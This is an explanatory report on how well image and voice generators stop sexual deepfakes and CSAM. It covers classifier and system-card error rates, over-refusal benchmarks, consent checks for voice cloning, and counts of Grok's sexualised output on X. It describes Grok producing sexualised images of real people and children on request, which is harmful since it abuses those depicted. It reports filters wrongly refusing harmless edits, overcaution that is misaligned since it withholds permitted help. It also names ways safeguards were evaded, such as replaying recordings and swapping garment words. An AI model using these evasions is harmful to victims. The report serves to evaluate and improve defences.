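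| Neutral instruction, unsafe picture | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Harmless edits, wrongly blocked | 14.0% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

Gemini and GPT Image responded mainly to the written instruction. When it was harmful, the picture made almost no difference. Gemini, for example, allowed 13.1% of these edits on safe pictures and 12.7% on unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues count refusals in the middle row as desirable but concede that this is debatable, since brightening an unsafe picture may add no new harm.

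Sexual pictures were the main exception. Across all nine instructions, Gemini allowed 65.2% of edits to safe pictures in the sexual category but only 24.4% of edits to unsafe ones. For GPT Image, the figures were 60.4% and 14.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the long history of nudity detectors. The hosted Qwen blocked 61.9% of requests that involved an unsafe sexual picture, while the downloaded version of the same model blocked none, so the filter was part of Alibaba's service, not the model.

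A filter that is good at detecting already sexual pictures does little to stop the typical abuser, who starts with an ordinary photograph. Yang and colleagues also tested 200 everyday photographs, which are closer to that case. Gemini blocked 88.8% of harmful instructions on these, about the same as before, but GPT Image's rate fell to 68.5%. The harmful instructions were written to suit all 11 categories, so neither figure measures recall for undressing requests specifically. The test also counted the systems' decisions rather than the resulting pictures, so some of the allowed edits may have been harmless.

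### How well classifiers recognise sexual images

Classifiers have improved a good deal since the first open image generators. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) tested three of them on 400 generated images that two annotators had labelled safe or unsafe. The Stable Diffusion safety checker agreed with the human labels 59.0% of the time. A 2023 classifier from the Unsafe Diffusion project, which sorts images into sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political categories, agreed 73.5% of the time, and OpenAI's moderation model agreed 89.2% of the time. These figures count missed unsafe images and wrongly flagged safe images together, so they don't show which error was more common.

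Commercial services do even better on plainly pornographic material. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested three of them on 1,000 unaltered pictures from LSPD, a dataset built for detecting pornography. OpenAI's service flagged 91.2% of the pictures as unsafe, Amazon's 96.2% and Google's 98.5%. If all 1,000 pictures were pornographic, these figures are the services' recall. The test doesn't measure wrongful blocks, because a service that flagged every picture would score 100%.

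Measuring false positives requires permissible pictures that resemble forbidden ones, and these are scarce. UnsafeBench, the source of Yang and colleagues' 660 pictures, contains 10,146 images, but its sexual category has only 683 unsafe and 371 safe ones, according to *KidsNanny* (2026). A false positive rate of 5% measured on 371 pictures has a margin of error of about two percentage points. *KidsNanny* also tested classifiers on 11,685 pictures from PASS, a much larger collection that deliberately excludes pictures with people in them. All the classifiers correctly passed about 99% of these pictures, but this result does not show how often they would wrongly block permissible pictures of people, such as swimmers.

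### Error rates of complete systems

OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures for a complete chain of filters in its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). The company wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images of all kinds, let the model generate the images, and used an automated grader to identify those that broke the rules. It then checked which of those images the prompt filter and the image filter would each have caught. The card covers a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request before producing an image.

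| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

These results are encouraging for layering filters. If the two filters made errors independently, their combined recall would be 97.1% in standard mode and 88.0% in thinking mode. The measured figures are only slightly lower, so a request that gets past one filter is only a little more likely than average to get past the other. That makes sense if one filter works mostly from text and the other from images.

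The thinking mode also shows that recall alone can mislead. Its filters caught a smaller share of the forbidden images, but the forbidden images they missed made up about the same share of all images. OpenAI had trained this mode to turn a forbidden request into a permissible picture, so the filters had far fewer forbidden images to catch, and those were presumably harder to detect.

The later card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 separates the results by type of content. For adversarial sexual prompts, the main model's safeguards blocked 89.1% and another 10.4% led to a safe picture, leaving a failure rate of 0.52%. In contrast, 83.1% of violent prompts led to a safe picture, so the system depends much more heavily on its filters for sexual content.

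The card doesn't state how many sexual prompts OpenAI used, but all of its percentages in that category fit a set of 193. If OpenAI used 193, one forbidden image got through with the main model (0.52%), two with a smaller model (1.04%) and four with Images 2.0 (2.07%). A single miss in 193 attempts is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%, and OpenAI says that none of these differences is statistically significant. The card also places "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a separate category with such things as religious satire. The main model's rate of forbidden images there was 1.64%. A sexual fake of a real woman could belong in either category, so neither figure measures intimate-image abuse directly.

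If each attempt independently had a 0.52% chance of producing a forbidden picture, 100 attempts would have about a 41% chance of producing at least one. These tests leave out account limits, which could stop a user from making that many attempts.

Other companies' generators have scored much lower in external tests. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* used the T2ISafety benchmark and rated 52% of responses from Google's Nano Banana Pro as safe, compared with 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Both models did worst on violent and disturbing content. Google's model tended to rewrite a request into something milder, while Seedream either blocked it or produced a highly toxic image. The gap between Google's 52% and OpenAI's 99% does not show that OpenAI's filters are that much better, because the prompts, rules and graders all differ.

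### Harmless requests that filters refuse

Neither of these 2026 cards gives a rate of wrongful refusals, although OpenAI measured one for GPT‑4o in 2025.

*OVERT* fills part of the gap for an earlier set of models. It used a language model to write prompts that sound risky but ask for something permissible, along with a harmful counterpart for each. The results below are for sexual content, the category closest to intimate-image abuse.

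| Generator | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68.0% | 100% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro (Black Forest Labs) | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 36.5% | 100% |
| DALL-E 3 for developers (OpenAI) | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (Stability AI) | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Across all nine categories in the benchmark, safer generators strongly tended to refuse more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean that a safer generator always refused more). But developers can partly avoid this trade-off. In the table, DALL-E 3 refused about half as many harmless prompts as Imagen 3 while stopping practically all the harmful ones. *OVERT* credits DALL-E's text filter, which uses a language model and so can take more account of context. Stable Diffusion had only its output checker, and it produced a harmful picture for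 about 60% of the harmful sexual prompts.

Ordinary users would meet far fewer refusals than this, because *OVERT* deliberately used borderline cases, keeping only prompts that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse. Some of the refusals may also have been correct. People who checked samples of the prompts that an automated judge had passed as harmless agreed with it in at least 92% of cases in every category, so a few of the prompts may have been harmful.

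Rewording harmless prompts can reduce refusals, but it can also change their meaning. When a language model rewrote the harmless sexual-content prompts in more neutral terms, refusals fell from 68.0% to 50.5% for Imagen 3 and from 36.5% to 7.0% for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. However, only 66.2% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so about a third would have produced a picture of something else.

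Editing systems make similar mistakes. On a set of pictures with risky themes, Gemini blocked 14.0% of harmless edits and GPT Image blocked 11.5%. On everyday photographs, they blocked 3.6% and 0.7%. Both systems also blocked about 20% of requests to blur or tone down an unsafe picture. These refusals seem particularly counterproductive because they could stop someone from hiding her own body in an image before showing it to a teacher or the police.

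Filters are most likely to wrongly block pictures that share visible features with pornography but have another purpose. A diagram for a breast examination, a photograph in a breastfeeding guide and a life drawing can all show a bare breast, and a swimwear catalogue shows a lot of exposed skin. Neither the purpose of a picture nor the consent of the person in it is usually clear from the image alone. A classifier that also receives the request can use words such as "for a nursing textbook", but a dishonest user can type those words too. *OVERT* reports a single rate for all its sexual-content prompts, so its results can't show whether medical requests are wrongly blocked more or less often than swimwear requests.

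Errors may also affect some people more than others, partly because of the rules. If a policy treats a woman's bare chest as nudity but not a man's, even a flawless classifier will refuse more pictures of women. A classifier trained mostly on images of light-skinned or slim people might misjudge everyone else. The same swimsuit also leaves more skin visible on a larger body, which could raise the classifier's score. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* points out that a safety engineer choosing a CSAM detector usually can't learn how often it misses AI-generated material or how its errors vary with gender and skin tone. OpenAI has since added a model card for its own CSAM image classifier to its *Deployment safety* page.

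The available test sets are also too small to show whether filters wrongly block pictures of one group more often than another. If a filter wrongly blocked 10% of permissible pictures of one group and 5% of another, a tester would need about 430 permissible pictures of each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The whole sexual category of UnsafeBench contains 371 pictures.

### Removing children from the training data

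Creţu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of training-data filtering as a defence against CSAM. They first tested whether software can find pictures of children, trying more than 20 methods on about 10,000 captioned pictures of people, 1,675 of which included a child. The method that found the most combined a list of words for children with a model that examines both the picture and its caption. It found 93.9% of the pictures with children but also flagged 35.0% of those without. A method that used only the picture found 87.9% and wrongly flagged 10.9%. Large generators learn from billions of pictures, so missing 6% of those with children would leave millions of them in the data.

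Creţu and colleagues then trained image generators from scratch on two collections, one of 2.3 million pictures and one of 34.3 million, with and without filtering. The filter removed about 27% of each collection. Testing these models by trying to make CSAM would have been illegal and unethical, so they used a harmless substitute, pictures of a child wearing glasses. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and how old the person looks. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses.

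Filtering made this harder but far from impossible. Someone using the filtered models needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success, which corresponds to a little over 20% per attempt. The children also looked older. In the smaller collection, raters put their average age at 7.6 without filtering and about 15 with it, but a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

Creţu and colleagues tested indirectly whether filtering training data with a perfect detector would stop a model from producing the filtered content. They used an existing model and a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained, so the training data could not have included the character. They tried 20 descriptions of the character, five times each, and never got a recognisable picture. This suggests that complete removal could protect a model that people can use only through its maker's service.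 But after they trained the model further on pictures of the character, it produced the character readily. They conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to models whose parameters stay private and none to open-weight models.

Filtering also worsens results for ordinary users. With one of the two collections, a model trained without images of children had more trouble producing a playground, presumably because most of the playground pictures included children. Requests for "mother" produced women who looked older. A more precise detector fixed some of these side effects but introduced others.

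Removing pictures of children from a training set does nothing for adult victims, but removing all pictures of people, or only nude ones, gives adults some protection. OpenAI researchers once removed all pictures of people and afterwards could not get the model to produce a person, though this makes a model useless for most purposes. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed pictures that scored high for nudity, but later researchers still obtained explicit images from it.

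One weakness of the experiment is that it tested only data filtering. A hosted service would also use classifiers to block forbidden pictures, and nobody has measured how much a partly filtered model adds to their protection. The trained models were also small by commercial standards. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well on larger models, since more pictures of children would survive the filter and the models would be better at combining what they had learned.

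### Limits of laboratory sets

None of these tests measures how well a filter recognises intimate-image abuse, because none of the test sets records consent. Their labels record whether a picture is sexual or breaks a company's rules. Blocking a nude that a performer commissioned of herself therefore counts as a success, and in a test of nudity detection, allowing an image that puts the colleague in the staff portrait in a bikini counts as a correct pass. A dataset that recorded consent would need real people to agree to the use of their photographs, including some in which they play someone who has not agreed.

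Test sets also stay the same while products and users change. OpenAI warns that its results apply only to a fixed set of adversarial prompts and the models and safeguards it tested, and that the rates don't reflect ordinary traffic. Its labels come from automated graders, which make mistakes.

The law has kept outside researchers from running the most direct test for CSAM, which is to prompt a generator for the material and see whether it produces any. Substitutes, such as pictures of a child wearing glasses, differ from CSAM in important ways. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures show faces and clothed bodies, whereas real CSAM may show no face. Detectors have the same problem. Some developers train them on real CSAM, which only a few organisations may lawfully handle, and others combine substitutes such as a nudity score and an estimated age. Tech Policy Press notes that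 the second kind can miss abuse in which the child's face isn't visible or the nudity isn't explicit. Researchers who can't lawfully hold the material can't measure how many such images a detector misses.

The "without right" exception in the EU's new ban leaves some room for testing, but it depends on national law, so a laboratory in one member state may be able to run a test that would be a crime in another. Some difficulties would remain even with lawful access. Creţu and colleagues found that raters sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a child, even when the only complication was that the child wore glasses.

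## Consent checks and filters in voice generators

Unlike an image filter, a voice generator can collect some evidence of consent by having the speaker say a particular sentence and checking that the voice matches the sample. Many services don't do this, and most tests of those that do were designed with fraud in mind, not sexual abuse.

### Cloning a voice from a short sample

A voice clone is a synthetic voice that sounds like a particular person. An encoder turns a recording of the person into numbers that describe the voice, and a decoder applies them to new speech, as *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains. The software can make the new speech from typed text or from a recording of someone else, whose voice it replaces. Early neural systems needed separate training for each speaker, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), but current ones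 can work from a short sample.

Alania-2, a Turkish speech generator from the company PatientDesk AI, clones a voice from a sample of 3 to 30 seconds. Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, scored how closely its clones resembled other recordings of the same speakers. The average score rose from 0.56 with 5 seconds of speech to 0.64–0.67 with 20–30 seconds. A voice message or a short social media video could be enough to clone a voice, although a noisy recording made the generator skip many words. Alania-2 also offers a "professional" clone, which takes one to five minutes of speech and a few minutes of extra training. In one comparison, this raised the score from about 0.65 to 0.77.

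### What each check establishes

| Check | What it examines | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkbox | The user's declaration | The user claimed to have permission | Whether the claim is true |
| Spoken consent phrase | A new recording, compared with the sample | A matching voice said the phrase | Whether the voice was live, and which uses the speaker accepted |
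| List of blocked voices | The sample or output, compared with public figures | The voice is not close to a listed one | Consent of everyone who is not listed |
| Text classifier | The words to be spoken | The classifier found no forbidden content | Whose voice it is, and sounds without words |
| Output comparison | The finished audio, compared with the account's approved voices | The audio uses an approved voice | Whether the speaker accepted these words |
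| Watermark and account records | Audio already released | Which service made it, and perhaps which account | Consent |

Only the spoken phrase, among these checks, provides evidence of consent from the person whose voice is being cloned. But agreeing to a clone does not mean agreeing to everything it might be used to say. A woman could let her partner clone her voice to narrate a family video, and he could later use the clone for sexual speech. The EU ban requires consent to the particular sexual output, so general consent to voice cloning would not be enough. An operator could combine the phrase with a text classifier that blocks sexual content, or ask the speaker to name the sexual use in the phrase.

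If a user supplies another person's recording instead of typing, the operator would have to transcribe it before a text classifier could check it. The transcript could still miss wordless sexual sounds.

Watermarks and account records help mainly after the audio has been released. According to *An update on our preparation for elections* by ElevenLabs, a large voice-cloning company, it requires contact and payment details from users of its cloning tools and uses them to block accounts linked to fraud. In January 2024, someone used a clone of President Biden's voice in automated calls to voters in New Hampshire. The security company Pindrop cleaned up a recording of the call, and ElevenLabs' classifier rated it an 84% match with ElevenLabs' technology. Voters had already received the calls by the time ElevenLabs banned the account responsible, a ban reported in Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs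 bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024).

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has also required providers whose systems were on the market before August to mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable format. Jarovsky notes that the marks must be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". Alania-2 labels its output as AI-generated in the headers of the web response but does not yet watermark the sound, so the label would probably disappear once someone saved the clip and posted it elsewhere.

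### Error rates for matching a live reading

According to Saygili and colleagues, a speaker who wants a professional clone from Alania-2 must read a random sentence aloud within 15 minutes of its appearing in their browser. The sentence comes from a pool of about three million. A speech recogniser checks the words, and the system compares the voice with the uploaded recordings. The random sentence keeps an abuser from submitting an old recording of the victim.

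To set the threshold, they compared recordings from 13 consenting speakers, using 84 pairs from the same speaker and 2,460 pairs from different speakers. They report that, at a similarity score of 0.45, the check wrongly rejects 0.5% of genuine readings and wrongly accepts 0.45% of impostors. The 0.45% corresponds to about 11 pairs. The 0.5% cannot be a simple count, because one rejection in 84 would be 1.2%, so it presumably comes from a fitted curve. Even with no rejections in 84 independent pairs, the true rate could be as high as 3.5%, and these pairs are not independent because they come from only 13 people.

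These figures also describe a naive impostor, who reads the sentence in a voice other than the victim's. An abuser could instead clone the victim's voice with another service and have the clone read the sentence. Alania-2's own instant clones score about 0.65 against real recordings of the same person, well above the 0.45 threshold if the two scores use the same scale, as they appear to. To prevent part of this problem, PatientDesk AI's service refuses to generate any sentence currently in use as a challenge, but it cannot control what other generators produce.

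The larger gap is that the check covers only professional clones. To make an instant clone, a user only has to declare that the speaker consented. ElevenLabs makes a similar distinction and requires "technological verification" for its Professional Voice Cloning tool. These companies check consent most carefully for their closest copies, but an instant clone may be good enough to humiliate someone.

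### Tests of commercial services

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, assessed six voice-cloning services that offered free or cheap tools and had a range of safeguards. Its testers tried to clone one employee's voice from publicly available audio. Brookman (2025), in *Statement of Justin Brookman*, told a US Senate subcommittee that they easily succeeded with four services: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. All four relied on a checkbox or a similar declaration.

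The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, required more. Descript asked for a recorded consent statement, which NBC Miami describes as hard to fake without a clone from another service. Accounts of Resemble AI's check differ. Brookman says it also required a specific phrase, while NBC Miami says it required users to record in real time, which the testers got around by playing a recording from a computer.

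The test covered only six products and one voice, so it can show that particular safeguards were missing but cannot establish an error rate. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* also says that the assessment relied partly on information from the companies, some of which did not respond.

A later test of Speechify suggests that asking speakers to read a script does not help unless the service checks that the recording matches it. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tested the service with law students for its *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated 27 July. By then, Speechify displayed a script for the speaker to read, but it accepted a recording that did not match. Users could also skip the script by uploading a file and ticking a box. The testers cloned the voices of a private individual and President Biden, and had the Biden clone repeat the message from the 2024 calls.

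The Consumer Federation of America also gave Speechify several scam scripts, including ones about a fake delivery fee and a grandchild in jail, and reports that the service read them all. It concludes that Speechify has no working filter for harmful text. The complaint is advocacy against the company, and the prompts it lists involve scams and political deception; none are sexual. The Consumer Reports assessment also focused on fraud. Both tests show that a stranger could clone someone's voice without consent, but neither measures how often a service would refuse to make the clone say something sexual.

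Political pressure has also focused on fraud. In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and Veed to ask how they verify consent, detect imitations of public figures and minors, and watermark audio, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*.

### Blocked voices and lawful users

ElevenLabs blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*. In a 2024 test, it stopped researchers from cloning the voices of US and British politicians but allowed clones of continental European politicians' voices, Michigan Public (2024) reports. Extending the list would fix that gap, but a list of famous voices would not protect private individuals such as a classmate or a former partner.

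A long list of blocked voices can also block many people who merely sound like someone on it. Suppose a service compares each new voice with 300 blocked voices and wrongly matches 0.45% of unrelated pairs, the rate for Alania-2's consent check. If the comparisons were independent, about 74% of lawful users would match at least one blocked voice. To wrongly block only 1% of them, the service would need a false match rate of about 1 in 30,000 per comparison. A threshold that strict would probably miss more real imitations. Impressionists and people who naturally sound like a celebrity would still have trouble, and voice matching cannot distinguish parody from deception.

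Consent phrases exclude people who have lost the ability to speak and want a clone made from old recordings, because they cannot read out a new sentence. Illness or age can also change a voice enough to prevent a match, and a speech recogniser may fail to recognise the words of someone with a speech impairment. None of the tests above measured these errors. Brookman recommends that companies consider supervising cloning instead of offering it as a do-it-yourself product. A supervised service could accept other evidence of consent from people who cannot use the phrase.

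These users may still want strong protection even if exceptions are made for them. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants in *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026) worried about others using their voices without consent and about how companies would store them. They proposed explicit consent, disclosure of synthetic voices and accountability for misuse.

Testing these systems also raises consent problems. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026), by an independent researcher, cloned the voices of roughly 40 to 120 professional voice actors in each test without their agreement, and defended this as a proportionate way to help prevent unauthorised cloning. The study also used a voice encoder reportedly trained on clips from commercial games, again without the actors' consent. The researcher could find no ready-made, consent-based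 encoder for that kind of speech.

### Voice models that people can download

As with image models, someone who runs an open-weight voice model on their own computer avoids the operator's checks and can also leave out any watermark that a separate program adds.

One such model, VoxCPM2, has 2.3 billion parameters and supports 30 languages. Saygili and colleagues used it to produce most of Alania-2's training data. They also trained the released model further on their own data, and that version was better than Alania-2 at cloning a voice from an English recording into Turkish, with a similarity score of 0.64 against 0.41. Weak checks at commercial services are therefore only part of the problem, although hosted services remain easier to use for people without technical skills.

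Developers can release a less capable model. PatientDesk AI kept Alania-2's parameters private but released a much smaller model with one synthetic voice and no cloning feature. The smaller model still gives the public a free tool for reading text aloud.

### Sexual audio and cloned soundtracks

Research on sexual deepfakes deals almost entirely with images and video. Evidence of sexual audio abuse comes mainly from victim services and does not show how common the abuse is. In a House of Lords debate in December 2025, Baroness Gohir said that her charity, the Muslim Women's Network, had received helpline cases involving intimate audio. She was speaking mainly about real recordings. Another peer, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), described AI-generated audio as a new form of abuse that the Revenge Porn Helpline had also raised.

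It is also unclear how often people add cloned voices to synthetic intimate videos. Brookman cites an analysis that found at least 244,625 videos on the leading deepfake pornography sites by 2023, but the figure does not separate videos with a cloned voice from those with the original sound or no sound.

A cloned voice could make a fake video more convincing and help viewers identify the person. It is also hard to filter when the abuser makes the video and the voice with different services. The voice service might receive only "I've missed you, come here", which is harmless by itself, while the video service has no information about the voice. The words take on a sexual meaning once the abuser combines the files in an ordinary editing program, where neither service can check the result.

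### Reporting and matching sound

People can report abusive audio to the platform that hosts it or to the company whose generator produced it. ElevenLabs has a form for reporting content made with its tools and says its automated systems and human moderators look for policy violations. It can suspend the account that made a clip but cannot delete copies on other companies' platforms.

Audio is harder to review than a picture because a moderator has to listen to it and cannot recognise the speaker from a face. If the caption doesn't name the victim, she may need to provide a recording of her own voice to show that the clip imitates her.

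The matching tools used for intimate images are of limited use for sound. In the Lords debate, Viscount Colville described two kinds of fingerprint, MD5 for video and PDQ for still images. PDQ depends on the visual pattern, so it cannot match a sound file. MD5 can match an exact copy of any file, but it fails if the file changes even slightly. Acoustic fingerprints, which music-recognition services use to identify songs, can find copies of a recording after compression or added noise. They could help find reposts of a sexual recording, whether real or synthetic.

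Like image matching, acoustic matching fails when an abuser generates a new clip. A platform could search for the victim's voice instead of a known recording, but this would also flag her real interviews and voice messages. The platform would have to judge the content of each match and store a biometric description of her voice.

### Whether the law covers sound alone

The EU ban expressly includes audio. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that introduced the ban, counts a credible voice as realistic even if it does not fully match the person's own, so an imperfect clone can qualify. The material must still depict intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and sound alone cannot show intimate parts. A cloned voice imitating the sounds of sex fits the definition more easily than one reading a sexual message, which may not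 count as explicit activity.

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to "intimate visual depictions", so its 48-hour removal deadline covers a video with a cloned voice but not an audio clip alone. Some state laws against AI impersonation, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, may cover a cloned voice whether or not the content is sexual. The NO FAKES Act of 2026, a federal bill that would protect voices and likenesses more generally, has passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously, according to RIAA's *Bipartisan Legislation Combating Harmful AI Deepfakes Earns Substantial Backing from Multiple Sectors*.

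Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* explains that the UK offences of creating or requesting a synthetic intimate image concern a "purported intimate image". That wording does not naturally include sound. Baroness Owen proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill to add intimate audio recordings, defined as recordings that "a reasonable person considers is sexual in nature". Because this definition did not require explicit activity, it would have avoided the EU's difficulty with sexual speech. In a December 2025 debate, Gohir criticised the government for leaving audio out and for apparently waiting for more cases. Parliament made further changes before the bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026, so the current law may differ from the position at that debate.

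## Observations of Grok before and after new filters

Laboratory tests use fixed prompts, so they don't show how much abuse a filter prevents once the public uses the generator. Grok on X is the closest thing to a before-and-after test. Its account posts pictures in public replies, which outsiders can count, and X restricted it in several steps in January 2026. Researchers and journalists sampled the pictures before and after those steps, but they counted different things, and X faced several other pressures in the same two weeks.

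### From image editing to the January restrictions

xAI rolled out Grok's image editing in December 2025. Anyone on X could reply to another person's post, tag Grok's account and ask for a change to the photograph. Requests to undress people grew during the month. They multiplied after 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns X, posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, counted 311,762 Grok images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December. That is a fourteenfold increase.

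The dates below come mostly from AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by a European non-profit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | French authorities open an investigation into sexual deepfakes made with Grok |
| 3 January | Musk warns that users who make illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as those who upload it |
| 8–9 January | X limits image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers |
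| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14–15 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation; X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |

In mid-January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. In a statement quoted by the broadcaster DW, X also promised to "geoblock" images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes, which means refusing to generate them where they are illegal. X did not say which places those were, according to Reuters. Neither measure covered Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual pictures in private.

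Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. AI Forensics found that users could generate abusive images with simple requests. The January events therefore test the effect of basic limits on a weakly protected generator. An operator whose filters already caught most abusive requests could not expect as large a change from adding another filter.

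### How many of the images were sexualised

Three groups estimated what share of Grok's images around the new year were sexualised. For *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the subject, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images and used a Google Gemini model to identify those showing a person in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to detect women and one to classify the picture as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images.

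| | Period | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised imagery of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December – 8 January | Men, women or children in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |

The widely repeated estimate of three million sexualised images comes from CCDH, which scaled it up from a sample. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualised, and Grok had made about 4.6 million images in total. With 20,000 random images, the sampling error in that share would be less than one percentage point. CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because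 it is based on 101 images in the sample, a count compatible with a total of about 19,000 to 28,000.

The estimates depend much more on the definition used than on chance. Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, and got 1.8 million images from nearly the same total. Genevieve Oh, the researcher who ran the Google searches for deepfakes, made a higher estimate in early January, calculating that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot.

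None of these figures measures intimate-image abuse. CCDH's definition would include a swimsuit picture of an invented woman, or one that a user requested of herself. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, or try to establish consent. Bouchaud gives some reason to think consent was often missing. About 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the person tagging Grok was not the author of the original post. But these percentages include posts asking Grok factual questions, and only about a quarter of the posts asked for an image.

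The figures for children also depend on judgements of apparent age. Bouchaud's classifier classified 2% of the images as showing people aged 18 or younger. A manual check of those images found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. CCDH's equivalent figure is 0.5%. CCDH counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, which is not a legal definition, though Vergnolle describes CCDH's 23,000 images as CSAM.

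The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, studied requests instead of images. For *Grok'd*, its analysts collected requests posted on X during one hour on 7 January and sorted 1,625 of them, of which 1,168 concerned pictures of women and 457 concerned pictures of men. CIR classed 98% of the requests about women and 66% of those about men as sexualised. The requests about men were more often meant to ridicule.

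More than half of the requests used similar or identical wording. CIR concludes that X could have stopped much of the abuse quickly by blocking key phrases, with little effect on other users. The finding is weaker than it looks because CIR had to find the requests by keyword search, which inevitably returns posts that share words. The requests also came from a week when the plainest wording worked, so users had no reason to try anything else.

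### Retests on X and on Grok's own site

Only AI Forensics measured Grok's output using the same definition before and after the restrictions. It found that the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half in the last week of December to below 10% on 13–14 January. The brief does not give the size of the later sample.

After the mid-January block, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. X had evidently changed how Grok handled the best-known request, but users could still sexualise someone by asking for a garment the block did not cover.

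Grok's app and website remained much more permissive. According to Euronews (2026), on 19 January AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Some contained deepfakes of political figures or people who appeared to be minors, which AI Forensics reported to French authorities. The brief does not explain how AI Forensics selected the conversations, so the result cannot be generalised to the whole service. xAI also permitted adult content on the app and website, so some of the pictures may have shown invented people.

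Shortly after X introduced the paywall, the website still required no login, and a CIR employee used it to alter a childhood photograph of themselves to show them in a bikini. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to identify two workarounds that people were using to make CSAM with Grok.

Nine Reuters reporters tried Grok after X had announced all of its restrictions, and it still generated sexualised material. xAI did not answer their detailed questions and repeatedly sent the stock reply "Legacy Media Lies." Because the reporters chose their own requests, the test does not measure how often the restrictions fail for ordinary users.

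By June 2026, WIRED was reporting that researchers saw fewer images in which Grok had undressed real people. This impression agrees with AI Forensics' figures, but it isn't backed by a count. The same report found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. One video shared on X showed a woman dancing in a bikini; she had sued xAI in January over earlier deepfakes of her.

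### What Grok still produced in February and March

The most careful sample dates from after the restrictions. X had refused Fontana and colleagues' request for data access under the Digital Services Act, so they set up ten accounts that checked Grok's public replies page at random times from 19 February to 27 March 2026. Each check returned about 20 recent conversations. They collected just over two million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image made by Grok, and they could still load the images in 50,041 of those.

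After a reviewer checked everything the detector flagged, 1,526 conversations, or 3.05%, counted as abusive. In each, the user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. Leaving out the 57 first-person requests lowers the share to 2.94%. The share was in the low single digits on most days and peaked slightly above 6%, so the abuse was continuous rather than confined to one bad week.

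The images in 1,436 conversations had disappeared, perhaps because X or the user had deleted them, so some abuse may have gone uncounted. Even if all of these conversations had been abusive, the share of abusive conversations would have been 5.8%. Abuse that the detector missed could raise it further.

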